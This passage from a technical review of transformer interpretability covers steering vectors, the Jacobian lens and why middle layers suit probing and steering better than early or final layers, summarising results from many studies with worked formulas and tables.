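| Function vectors, original settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, strength and number of heads tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

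In 24 to 31% of the pairs, no layer reached half of the accuracy with examples, even with the best strength and number of heads for the function vectors. Some models did not respond at any layer. These figures are slightly optimistic, because picking the best of many settings on only 50 test words favours lucky scores. Tuning the strength and the number of heads raised the share of pairs that reached half from 47% to 76%, which suggests that much of the failure under the original settings had little to do with the layer.

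Even when steering works, the choice of layer matters. Da Silva and colleagues found that the best layers varied widely between models and tasks, and that task vectors did far better at their best layer than on average across layers. A layer that works in one model is therefore a poor default for another. Even closely related models can respond differently to the same vectors. When Sinii and colleagues moved a full set of vectors from Qwen2.5-7B to the chat version of that model, the vectors produced 55% of the gain from the chat model's own vectors. Vectors from the mathematics version made the chat model worse.

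Braun instead studied how the effect of steering varies between behaviours and inputs within one model at one layer. He steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-answer questions and measured how much steering changed the difference between the two answers' logits. For some questions the change had the wrong sign. Two measurements on the activations predicted which behaviours he could steer reliably.

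The first is how well the differences from the individual training pairs agree. The steering vector is the average of these differences. If there are many differences of similar length, the cosine between each one and the steering vector is about the square root of the typical cosine between two differences, so a typical cosine of 0.25 between differences gives about 0.5 with the steering vector. A behaviour with low agreement has no single direction that suits all inputs. The second is how well the activations for the two answers separate along the steering vector, measured by the distance between their means relative to their spread.

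Vectors from seven different wordings of the training prompts had different directions but similar average success, and largely the same behaviours remained hard to steer. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

The apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the layer where emotions are easiest to read is a poor place to steer may come from a difference in what was compared. Braun compared behaviours at a single layer, where the rest of the network is the same for all of them, so differences in separation can have a visible effect. Comparing layers also changes which part of the network processes the added vector. A behaviour might be easier to steer at another layer if its training pairs agree better there, but experiments at layer 13 cannot show how often this happens. At any layer, a fixed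 vector makes the same change to the activations for every input.

In experiments by Azizi and colleagues, changing the vector helped more than changing the layer. They added the difference-in-means vector for refusal to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make it refuse more harmful requests, but the refusal rate fell from 78% to 36–44% across the layers they tried. They then removed the part of the vector that lies along the 15 directions to which the output is most sensitive, typically 1–5% of its squared length. Adding the corrected vector at the same layers raised the rate to 88–98%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the original vector lowered the rate from 62% to 24–52%, and the corrected one raised it to 74–76%.

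## What the middle layers do

In the comparisons so far, the layers that worked well for reading a concept or steering with it are mostly between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network. Several research groups have looked for changes in how a transformer works across its layers that could explain this. They deleted layers, compared directions between layers, estimated how later layers transform an activation, and measured the geometry of the activations. Each method separates a middle part of the network from an early and a late part, but the boundaries differ between methods.

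### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) either deleted one layer of a GPT-2 or Pythia model, so that the residual stream passed straight to the next layer, or swapped two adjacent layers. Deleting the first layer or swapping it with the second ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Deleting or swapping middle layers did much less harm. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy, and those with more layers lost less.

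Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. If A and B are the functions that the two layers compute, the normal order turns an activation h into

h + A(h) + B(h + A(h))

and the reverse order turns it into

h + B(h) + A(h + B(h))

The results are equal if neither layer's output depends on what the other has just written. Adjacent middle layers therefore seem to work mostly with information that was in the residual stream before either ran. We would expect this if directions there stay usable for several layers. However, the accuracy is an average over all tokens, so it could hide larger errors on particular kinds of text.

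From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that models process text in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines the pieces of words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
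| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features and candidates that are no longer useful | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

To find the neurons that promote tokens, they multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix and looked for neurons that strongly raise the logits of a few tokens.

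Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and note that several stages can run at once. Much of the evidence for the second stage comes from earlier probing and steering experiments, including Marks and Tegmark's on truth, so it can't explain why probing and steering work well in these layers.

### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The logit lens shows little in the first half of a network, either because the activations there favour no particular words or because the lens reads them in the wrong coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, developed at the AI company Anthropic to correct for the mismatch in coordinates. The J-lens estimates what the remaining layers do to an activation on average.

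Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to the activation h at layer l. The layer's output changes from h + F(h) to h + δ + F(h + δ), a difference of about

δ + F′δ = (I + F′)δ

where F′ is the matrix of derivatives of F and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Every remaining layer multiplies the change by a matrix of this kind, so the last activation changes by about Kδ, with

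K = (I + F′_L₋₁) ⋯ (I + F′ₗ₊₁)(I + F′ₗ)

This product, the Jacobian, gives the effect of a change on the same token. Attention also carries the change to later tokens, each with its own K.

The logit lens amounts to setting K = I, which ignores every F′. This is a fair approximation near the output, where few factors remain, and the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers. They differ more in earlier layers, where many factors remain.

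K depends on the text. In one text, a direction may raise the logit of "yes" only because of the question that came before. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged K over 1,000 texts, over all tokens in them, and over the effects on each token itself and all later ones. The result is one matrix Jₗ per layer, and the lens is

logits = U · norm(Jₗhₗ)

The writing vectors that Gangloff compared with concept vectors come from this matrix, and Gurnee and colleagues call them J-lens vectors. Apart from a common factor, a token's logit in the lens is the dot product of its J-lens vector with h. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that these vectors still work for steering after the averaging because the effect of a small change is linear in K, so the average effect over texts equals the effect computed with the average matrix.

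The averaging favours directions that have a consistent effect across texts, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose that a step along (1, 0) raises the score of "yes" by 1 in every text, while a step along (0, 1) raises it by 3 in half of the texts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. In any single text, the most effective direction is (1, 3) or (1, −3), which lies mostly along the second axis. Averaged over all the texts, the effects of the two steps are 1 and 0, so the J-lens vector for "yes" is (1, 0).

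An average like this need not resemble any of the matrices that went into it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, found such a mismatch in four open models. They also proved that the size of the lens's response to a direction v is a product of three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_tokens(v) · ρ_texts(v)

The first factor is the average size of the effect of a step along v in individual cases. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far the effects agree across later tokens and across texts. In the example, the direction (0, 1) has an effect of size 3 but an agreement of 0 across texts, so the product is 0. The lens gives more weight to directions with large effects that last over many tokens and don't depend on the context.

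### What the lens finds at each depth

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 25 evenly spaced layers, and gave each layer's position as a percentage of the depth. They measured the sharpness of the readout by computing the excess kurtosis of the token scores, which is zero for a bell curve and large when a few scores are far above the rest. The kurtosis was near zero through the first third of the network, so the early readouts look much like noise. It then rose, and fell again in the last few layers.

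They also measured how often the top-scoring token at one position was also the top-scoring token at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions. This persistence was near chance in the early layers, rose steeply at about the same depth as the sharpness, and peaked in the middle layers. It fell in the final layers, where the lens increasingly shows the next token. Part of the pattern may come from the lens, which favours lasting effects, but it also favours them in the early layers, where there was almost no persistence.

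The third measurement is how strongly the next layer responds. Gurnee and colleagues passed a vector of length 1 through the next layer's feed-forward part, measured the length of the output, and divided it by the median output length for random vectors.

| | Before the middle band | Within the band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | about 1 | rises to about 10 | falls |
| Output vectors of single neurons | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

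The result extends to some sparse autoencoder features. Those best aligned with the J-lens vectors were amplified most, while the least aligned half stayed near the random level. In the first layers of the band, the best-aligned features were amplified even more than the J-lens vectors. A single vector is an unrealistic input, though, because a feed-forward part's response also depends on the rest of the activation.

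These measurements, together with next-token accuracy and the number of dimensions that the lens vectors span, put the middle band at about 38 to 92% of the model's depth. To see what the model uses this band for, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions from the activations at each position. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on multi-step reasoning questions but hardly changed on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. The model can therefore represent and use a concept such as sentiment in the middle layers without relying on the directions that the lens finds.

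### What the lens misses

About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once in the middle band. Together they explain at most 10% of the activation variance beyond what the same number of random vectors explains. This is compatible with their strong effects because variance depends on how much activations differ along a direction, while the lens measures the effect of changing them along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by the lens can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance.

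The same split appears inside concept vectors. Gurnee and colleagues took the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept, subtracted the average over 100 other concepts, and approximated the result by a sum of 16 J-lens vectors. This sum accounted for only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance, a cosine similarity of about 0.25. They then asked the model to think of an example of a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another in the activations.

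| Vectors used for the swap, scaled to equal strength | New item among the five most probable answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two items | 88% |
| Part of the concept vectors within the J-lens sum | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Most of a concept vector thus does very little to make the model name the concept, although it may help a probe recognise it. This agrees with Gangloff's low cosines between concept vectors and writing vectors. It also means that the band from 38 to 92% applies to concepts the model can express in a single token.

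The lower boundary is less certain than the upper one. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may miss content in the first third of the network, because its approximation, which is based on small changes, has to hold through many more layers from there. An experiment that doesn't use the lens gives some evidence for the boundary. When inputs are ambiguous, activations begin to switch sharply between two readings at about the same depth, 38%.

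Gurnee and colleagues compared the arrangement of the J-lens vectors at different layers and found three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle, and a short end. A reanalysis of the open model Gemma-4-31B found the same blocks but attributed the similarity among early layers to the choice of metric, which gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight. In Gemma's early layers, the strongest directions added a tiny amount to the scores of a huge number of tokens, many of which never occurred in the test texts. The metric makes such directions look important, although they barely change what the model writes.

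The reanalysis is unfinished and covers one model, and nobody has repeated it on Claude. If it is right, the early layers may differ from each other more than the block suggests. The reanalysis does not directly affect the sharpness, persistence and amplification results, which also change at about 38%, but those results rely on the same lens.

### High-dimensional and compressed at once

Two studies seem to contradict each other about the middle layers. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* that activations vary along the most dimensions in these layers. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that activations there collapse almost onto a single direction.

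Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which activations vary around a given one, even if they lie on a curved surface. They took the last token's activation from 10,000 snippets of text at a time and looked at the distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ. If rₖ is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, then roughly

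d = ln 2 / ln(r₂ₖ / rₖ)

If the distance must grow 1.41 times to include twice as many neighbours, the dimension is 2. If it must grow only 1.05 times, the dimension is about 14.

The five models each had 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, but the intrinsic dimension of those activations was only on the order of ten. It was high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 in four of the models, and from layer 17 to 23 in OPT-6.7B. This peak disappeared when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, and it was absent in an untrained model, so it seems to come from learned processing of coherent text.

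Probe accuracy also changed around the peak in dimension. Probes for sentence length became less accurate during the peak, while probes for swapped words or a word that doesn't fit the sentence reached or came close to their best accuracy. Linear classifiers for sentiment and toxicity levelled off within the peak and stayed accurate afterwards. In OPT, both the peak and these changes came later, which is better evidence of a connection than if they had occurred at the same depth in every model. This is still a correlation, because Cheng and colleagues did not change the dimension to see what would happen.

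Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied the activations of all tokens in a single prompt. Their account begins with attention sinks. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. Many heads put most of it on the first token, which contributes almost nothing to the output. In models with attention sinks, the first token's activation typically becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer at the depth where the sinks appear.

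To measure compression, they stacked the activations into a matrix, one row per token, and computed its singular values σⱼ, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The compression measure is the entropy

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, with pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σ σᵢ²

It is low if one direction dominates. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a bound that implies

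p₁ ≥ M / (M + R)

and a somewhat stronger one if the other activations point partly along the first. Consider a prompt of 101 tokens in which the first activation has length 1,000 and the other 100 have length 10. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 10,000, so one direction accounts for at least 99% of the total. The entropy is at most 0.15 bits, even if the other 100 activations are all perpendicular to each other. Without the first token, those 100 activations would have an entropy of 6.6 bits.

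An experiment supports this explanation. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, that token's activation stayed small. The entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and no attention sinks formed. In some other models, sinks persisted without the compression.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Entropy describes how activations are distributed within a single prompt, including one extremely long activation that is nearly the same for every prompt. Intrinsic dimension describes how the last token's activation varies between thousands of prompts. In the 101-token example, the last token could vary in any number of ways between texts without raising the entropy above 0.15 bits. Intrinsic dimension is more relevant to concept directions, because researchers estimate them from differences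 between texts.

This also weakens one explanation for why middle layers perform well. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated Skean and colleagues' comparison on 32 embedding tasks with larger models. Scores were best at 25 to 75% of the depth, where they were 10 to 20% higher than in early and late layers. They suggest that compression helps because it discards irrelevant information. But a first-token activation with a large norm discards nothing from the other tokens, and a linear classifier applied to the last token at that layer would work equally well if the first token's norm were reduced. Their ablations measured entropy and attention sinks, so they don't show whether compression improves the scores.

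Attention sinks could also help preserve the information already in a token's activation. A head that attends to the first token adds almost nothing to the current token. If many heads in the middle layers do this, those layers bring in less new information from other tokens, so the existing information is more likely to last.

### Where the boundaries fall

| Method | Start of the middle part | End of the middle part |
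|---|---|---|
| Cosines between concept vectors (Gangloff) | 25% | 70% |
| Peak in intrinsic dimension (Cheng and colleagues) | about 20% (OPT: 53%) | about 63% (OPT: 72%) |
| Long first-token activation (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues) | at most 20% | 85% |
| Jacobian lens (Gurnee and colleagues) | 38% | 92% |
| Deleted layers and types of neuron (Lad and colleagues) | after the first layers | 50% (predictions begin) or 90% (sharpening) |

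Apart from OPT, the ranges in the first four rows all include the layers between about 38% and 63% of the depth. Their starting points differ by almost 20 percentage points and their end points by almost 30. Some of this variation comes from differences between models, as OPT shows, but the methods also respond to different changes. For example, intrinsic dimension can fall while the J-lens still finds lasting concepts. The boundaries also depend on conventions, such as Cheng and colleagues' choice to end the peak where its downward slope begins to flatten.

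Gradual change alone would not produce the blocks. If directions turned at the same rate at every layer, the similarity between two layers would depend only on how far apart they are, and no boundary would stand out. But Gurnee and colleagues note that sampling only 25 layers makes their blocks look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually or have smaller blocks within the large ones.

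The middle layers also vary with depth. Around the midpoint, neurons that promote particular tokens begin to appear, and the logit lens output starts to approach the final prediction. A direction at 70% of the depth is more likely to promote particular words than one at 40%, even though both may be in the middle band of the J-lens.

### Why directions here can be abstract, lasting and effective

About a third of the way through the network, attention has combined information from many tokens, and the accuracy of probes for meaning has largely levelled off. Later layers do most of the conversion into a next-token prediction. A direction estimated in the middle layers can therefore reflect what a text is about, with less influence from its individual words or from the word that comes next.

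Such a direction lasts because each layer adds a limited change to the residual stream, and perhaps because many attention heads add almost nothing. But it doesn't last indefinitely. Gangloff's concept vectors drift over 10 to 11 layers. Cheng and colleagues found a sign of even faster change at the peak in intrinsic dimension, where a text's nearest neighbours at one layer predicted its neighbours for fewer of the following layers than elsewhere in the network.

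This seems to conflict with Gangloff's finding that the arrangement of concepts stays almost fixed across the same layers. The reason is probably that a concept vector averages over dozens of texts. Each layer adds details about individual texts, which can change their nearest neighbours, but most of these details cancel in the average. A shared rotation can't explain the conflict, since rotations preserve distances and so would preserve neighbours.

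The number of layers remaining after a vector is added matters for steering. In a 32-layer model, a vector added after layer 13 passes through 19 more layers, while one added after layer 29 passes through three. The feed-forward parts of the middle layers also respond unusually strongly to some directions, and attention heads carry those directions to later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that best copy J-lens vectors from token to token. This reduced how often the model reported a concept they had inserted earlier in the text, from 54% of trials to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate.

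Gangloff's steering results fit this account. In a 28-layer model, adding concept vectors worked best at layers 8 to 16 (29 to 57% of the depth) and about half as well at layers 4 and 24. But these results use the measure based on the concept vectors themselves. A second language model did not judge the texts to be more about the concept, whichever layer the vectors were added to.

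## Why early layers are less dependable

Before the first layer, an activation depends only on the token and, in models such as GPT-2, on its position. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, used sentence pairs that show what is missing:

- The dark cloud brings heavy rain
- The data cloud stores my photos

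"Cloud" is the third word in both sentences, so it starts with the same vector in both, and no probe on that vector can distinguish the weather sense from the computing sense. But a probe on the average of all the vectors in a sentence could easily separate the two sentences, because only one contains "rain" and only the other contains "photos". That probe would be detecting those words, so it might misclassify "My photos show a cloud", where the cloud is in the sky.

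A single layer brings much of a text's vocabulary into the last token's activations. In Llama-3-8B, *What are They Thinking?* trained probes for ambition on the last token of short texts. Accuracy was near 50% at the embeddings, 81% after the first layer and 91% after layer 15. Averaged embeddings gave 87%, so a probe could reach 81% without any information about how the words combine.

Directions taken from the embeddings also work poorly in later layers. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) subtracted the embedding of "Calm" from that of "Anger" and added the result at layer 20 of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. This barely made the text angrier. A vector taken from just before layer 2 had a larger effect, but still less than the usual steering vector. Early activations are much shorter vectors than those at layer 20, so the weak effects may be partly due to length.

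### Joining word pieces into words

Even the meaning of a single word may be missing at first, because tokenizers split many words into pieces. The model combines these pieces in its early layers, a process called detokenization. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced this process in Llama 2-7B, numbering its 32 layers from 0.

One experiment artificially split English words that are normally one token. The success score is the cosine similarity, at layer 30, between the activation at the last piece and the activation for the intact word. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" works well. But after "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet". In the highest-scoring fifth of splits, the most probable next token matched that of the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest-scoring fifth.

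To find out which parts of the network join the pieces, Busigin and Pinter paired a successful split with a failed one. They copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run, and measured how much closer this brought the failed run to the successful run's word. A score of 0% means no change, and 100% means that the failed run represents that word as well as the successful run does.

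| | Pairs with the same last piece | Pairs with the same first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Successful split (score) | po + or (0.91) | fo + lder (0.94) |
| Failed split (score) | err + or (0.48) | fo + od (0.51) |
| Effect of copying the attention output at layer 1 | 53% | 1% |
| Effect of copying the feed-forward output at layer 1 | at most 28% | 53% |

When the last piece is the same in both runs, the difference between them must come from the first piece, and only attention can carry it. When the first piece is the same, attention passes on nearly the same vector in both runs, and the difference arises when the feed-forward part combines that vector with the last piece. Joining the pieces therefore takes two steps, both mainly at layer 1. The attention step is fairly specific to split words. Copying the attention output had an effect of 51% for split words, but only 6% on the same measure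 for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat".

Words split into more pieces take more layers. Copying the whole activation at the last piece closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. The depth also varies between models. For two-piece words, six models with rotary position encodings, which give attention direct access to the distance between tokens, reached 80% at layers 1 to 3. Five models that add a learned vector for each position reached it at layers 5 to 10, which is about a third of the way through the network in OPT-6.7B. These five belong to only three model families, so position encoding may not be the sole cause. The method can't test rare names and technical terms that the tokenizer always splits, because they have no intact version for comparison.

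Detokenization helps explain why removing an early layer harms a model more than removing a middle one. When Busigin and Pinter removed the feed-forward output at layer 1, the average score of successful splits fell from 0.95 to 0.78. The average stayed above 0.93 when they removed the feed-forward output at any single layer after layer 3.

Deleting the first layer ruined predictions in the experiments by Lad and colleagues. Detokenization can't fully explain this, because it also happened in GPT-2 models, where joining tokens is spread over many layers. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. This is almost literally true in Pythia, where attention and the feed-forward part run in parallel, so the first feed-forward part receives only the current token. Later layers were trained on the output of this extended embedding, and without it they receive activations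 unlike any from training.

### When the model settles on one reading

Once the words are complete, the model may still have to choose between possible readings. Gurnee and colleagues tested how this happens in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by creating inputs between two countries. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings,

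e = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A

and increased α from 0 (country B) to 1 (country A). They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from B towards A:

share = (h − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

Here h is the activation for the mixture, and h_A and h_B are the activations for the pure inputs at the same layer. The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A.

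In the early layers, the share rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to α. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some threshold value of α, with about the same sharpness in every layer. The Jacobian lens gave similar results. For unmixed inputs, it showed the country after a few layers, but for the most ambiguous mixtures it showed neither country until about 38% of the depth.

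The vector h_A − h_B is a concept direction for "A rather than B", and it separates the pure inputs perfectly at every layer. For a mixture with α = 0.4, projecting an early layer's activation onto this direction gives about 0.4 whether the prompt's threshold is 0.3 or 0.5. The later layers, however, settle on A if the threshold is 0.3 and on B if it is 0.5. The early projection therefore measures how much the input favours A, but not which country the rest of the network will use. Even for the most ambiguous mixtures, activations in the middle and late layers favoured one country or the other, depending on the prompt.

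Some smoothness near the input is inevitable because the input is itself a smooth mixture and few layers have acted on it. No real token has a mixed embedding like this, and the experiment covers only country names in one model.

Real ambiguous words show a similar but more gradual change. Scott and colleagues measured one minus the cosine similarity between the activations of the same word in two senses. In Qwen2.5-32B, this distance rose from a median of 0.38 in roughly the first quarter of the layers to 0.63 in the middle half. In Llama-3.2-3B, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.55, so much of the separation was already present in the early layers. Word order alone doesn't explain this early separation, because words with a single meaning, in pairs such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", had an early distance of only 0.11.

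### Why an early push is hard to control

A vector added near the input passes through almost the whole network, and its effect on the output may not be proportional to its strength. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last token's activations after the first layer, A and B, from two prompts. They replaced A with A + α(B − A) and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved.

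For two prompts with different continuations, the final activation hardly changed at first as α increased, then jumped and levelled off. For two similar prompts, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust", it changed almost in proportion to α. The jumps were absent before training and became sharper with more training and in larger models. When Janiak and colleagues made the replacement after layer 7 of a 28-layer model, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump. They saw similar results in several model families, though not in Gemma.

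A simple rule shows how such jumps can build up over many layers. Suppose that every layer turns a share s into 3s² − 2s³, which moves values below 0.5 towards 0 and values above 0.5 towards 1. A researcher adds 0.2 to the share:

| Share before and after the push | Difference one layer later | Difference five layers later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 → 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.94 |

Adding the vector with one layer left has a moderate effect from either starting point. With five layers left, it has no effect from one starting point and a nearly maximal effect from the other. The starting point depends on the text, so the same vector can be useless for one prompt and far too strong for another.

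Later layers can also undo a change to an early activation by recomputing the original information. Scott and colleagues took an ambiguous word's activation in one context and substituted it for the same word's activation in a second context. They then counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens matched those of the first context. For words with unrelated meanings, the overlap was 23 to 34% when they swapped early activations and 66 to 79% when they swapped middle ones. They had selected pairs whose predictions overlapped by less than 40% without a swap, so the early swaps had little or no effect. The surrounding words still came from the second context, and later attention could probably recover the word's original meaning from them.

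It is not entirely clear which token they swapped. One of their pairs is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These models read from left to right, so "bank" has the same activation in both sentences at every layer, and swapping that activation would change nothing.

*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) tracked the effect of an early push more directly, in diffusion language models, which gradually refine the whole text instead of writing one token at a time. A push at layer 6 changed the model's internal signal for how far generation had progressed. Probes at later layers showed the signal drifting back, and by the final layers it was almost the same as without the push. Only pushes towards extreme values left a lasting difference.

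Transformer layers also partly reverse what the previous layer added. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second layer removes a fifth of what the first added. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed in response.

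They suggest that one reason steering needs such strong vectors is that layers correct each other. This can only partly explain why early steering is weak, because the middle layers, where steering often works, also correct each other. But an early vector passes through more of these corrections. A steering vector also comes from outside the network, and layers may not process it like the previous layer's output.

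*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) reports that small random changes to the embeddings grew rapidly over the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. These results seem to conflict with the evidence above, but a disturbance can grow and still lose its original effect if the growth is in other directions. The shifts that Sinii and colleagues measured also drifted in direction.

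Steering at early layers can have weak or misdirected effects. *TopoSteer* (2026) found that steering a Llama model with 8 billion parameters using difference-in-means vectors barely changed performance at early layers but improved it at layer 15. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the tokens that early steering promoted were less often related to the target concept.

### What early layers represent well

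These problems mainly affect concepts that depend on context. Rizwan and colleagues used probes to show that early layers are a good place to read properties of the token itself, such as its identity.

Early layers also represent well whether the model has joined a split word correctly, and for this property an early direction is more dependable than a later one. Busigin and Pinter took the difference in means between the most and least successful fifths of splits at layer 2 of Llama 2-7B. This direction separated successes from failures on new isolated words with an AUC of 0.94. A direction estimated from words in Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. Leaving out the middle three fifths made the task easier than it would be in practice. The direction from isolated words also reached 0.91 on new words in sentences, so it doesn't depend much on context. In deeper layers, a direction estimated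 from isolated words transferred less well to sentences, because the activation at the word's last piece also contained information from the rest of the sentence.

Early interventions can also work, as Sinii and colleagues showed with vectors trained at the first layers. In models that process images and text, an early layer can be the best place to steer. *Line of Sight* (2025) computed steering vectors from images of two classes and added them at the image tokens, where they had more effect at earlier layers. Setting all the image tokens' activations to zero was catastrophic in the early layers but made almost no difference after layer 12. By then, the model had apparently moved the information it needed to other tokens, so adding a vector to the image tokens had less effect.

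## Why the final layers differ

After the last layer, a transformer rescales the activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token. No later attention head or neuron can transform the activation, so any information that should influence the next token must already be in a form that this multiplication can use. The loss in next-token training depends only on the probabilities computed from these scores. The next-token prediction therefore determines how the last activation is organised, and the layers just before it increasingly share that organisation.

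### What a vector does at the last layer

Let h be the last activation after rescaling, and let u_A be the row of the unembedding matrix for token A. The softmax divides every token's probability by the same sum, which cancels in a ratio, so

log [P(A) / P(B)] = h·(u_A − u_B)

If a researcher adds αv to h, this log ratio changes by

αv·(u_A − u_B)

The change doesn't depend on the activation h, so it is the same in every text. If it is 2, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. When A and B are the only likely tokens, this raises the probability of A from 50% to 88% in one text and from 1% to 7% in another. A becomes much more likely than B in the first text but remains unlikely in the second, only because the starting scores were different.

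Researchers usually add the vector before the rescaling, which in most current models divides the activation by a multiple of its length. Adding a long vector can therefore also shrink the differences between the existing scores. Suppose an activation has length 400 and the added vector is perpendicular to it. A vector of length 40 raises the total length to 402 and shrinks the differences by only 0.5%, while one of length 400 raises it to 566 and shrinks them by 29%. The vector's own contribution to the scores also varies with the text, because it is about half as large when the text produces an activation twice as long.

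At any earlier layer, the added vector also changes what the remaining layers write, and that depends on the text in less predictable ways.

### Directions for output words

Park, Choe and Veitch built a theory of concept directions on this formula in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They define a concept as anything about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. "King" and "queen" differ only in sex, and "king" and "roi" only in language. A concept is linear in the unembedding matrix if the differences between the vectors for such word pairs are parallel, so that u_queen − u_king points the same way as u_woman − u_man.

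Call this shared direction c. The formula for the log ratio then gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = k h·c

with a positive number k for each pair of words. A linear probe along c therefore reads the odds of the female word against the male one, whichever pair the text calls for.

Steering along c can also change the scores for other concepts. Suppose c is (1, 0) for sex and (0.6, 0.8) for language. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the score for sex by 1 and the score for language by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) instead raises the score for sex by 0.8 and doesn't change the score for language, because its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is zero. Park and colleagues prove that adding a vector like (0.8, −0.6) changes the probability of the target concept without affecting the concepts that can vary independently of it.

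The angle between the two concepts in this example is partly arbitrary. If a researcher transforms all rows of the unembedding matrix by an invertible matrix A, and all last activations by the inverse transpose of A, every dot product stays the same, and so does every output probability. For example, the A that turns (x, y) into (x + y, y) leaves (1, 0) unchanged but turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), so two perpendicular directions now have a cosine of 0.71. Parallel differences stay parallel under every such A. Consistent with this, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, summarises a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

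Since training doesn't fix the angles, Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product with one that makes independent concepts perpendicular. They call it the causal inner product and estimate it by

⟨c, c′⟩ = cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c′

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the rows of the unembedding matrix over the whole vocabulary. The estimate assumes that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept tells us nothing about the value of an independent one. Whether a word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Other products would meet the same conditions, and they chose the simplest. It gives the steering vector directly as Σ⁻¹c, so a researcher can compute it from pairs of words without running the model on any text.

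They tested this on Llama 2-7B with 27 concepts, such as plurals, verb tenses and capital cities. For 26 of them, differences between paired words lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, such as "bus" and "seats". A direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French from Spanish passages in Wikipedia. When they added the male-to-female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" became the most probable next word, and at higher strengths "king" dropped out of the top five.

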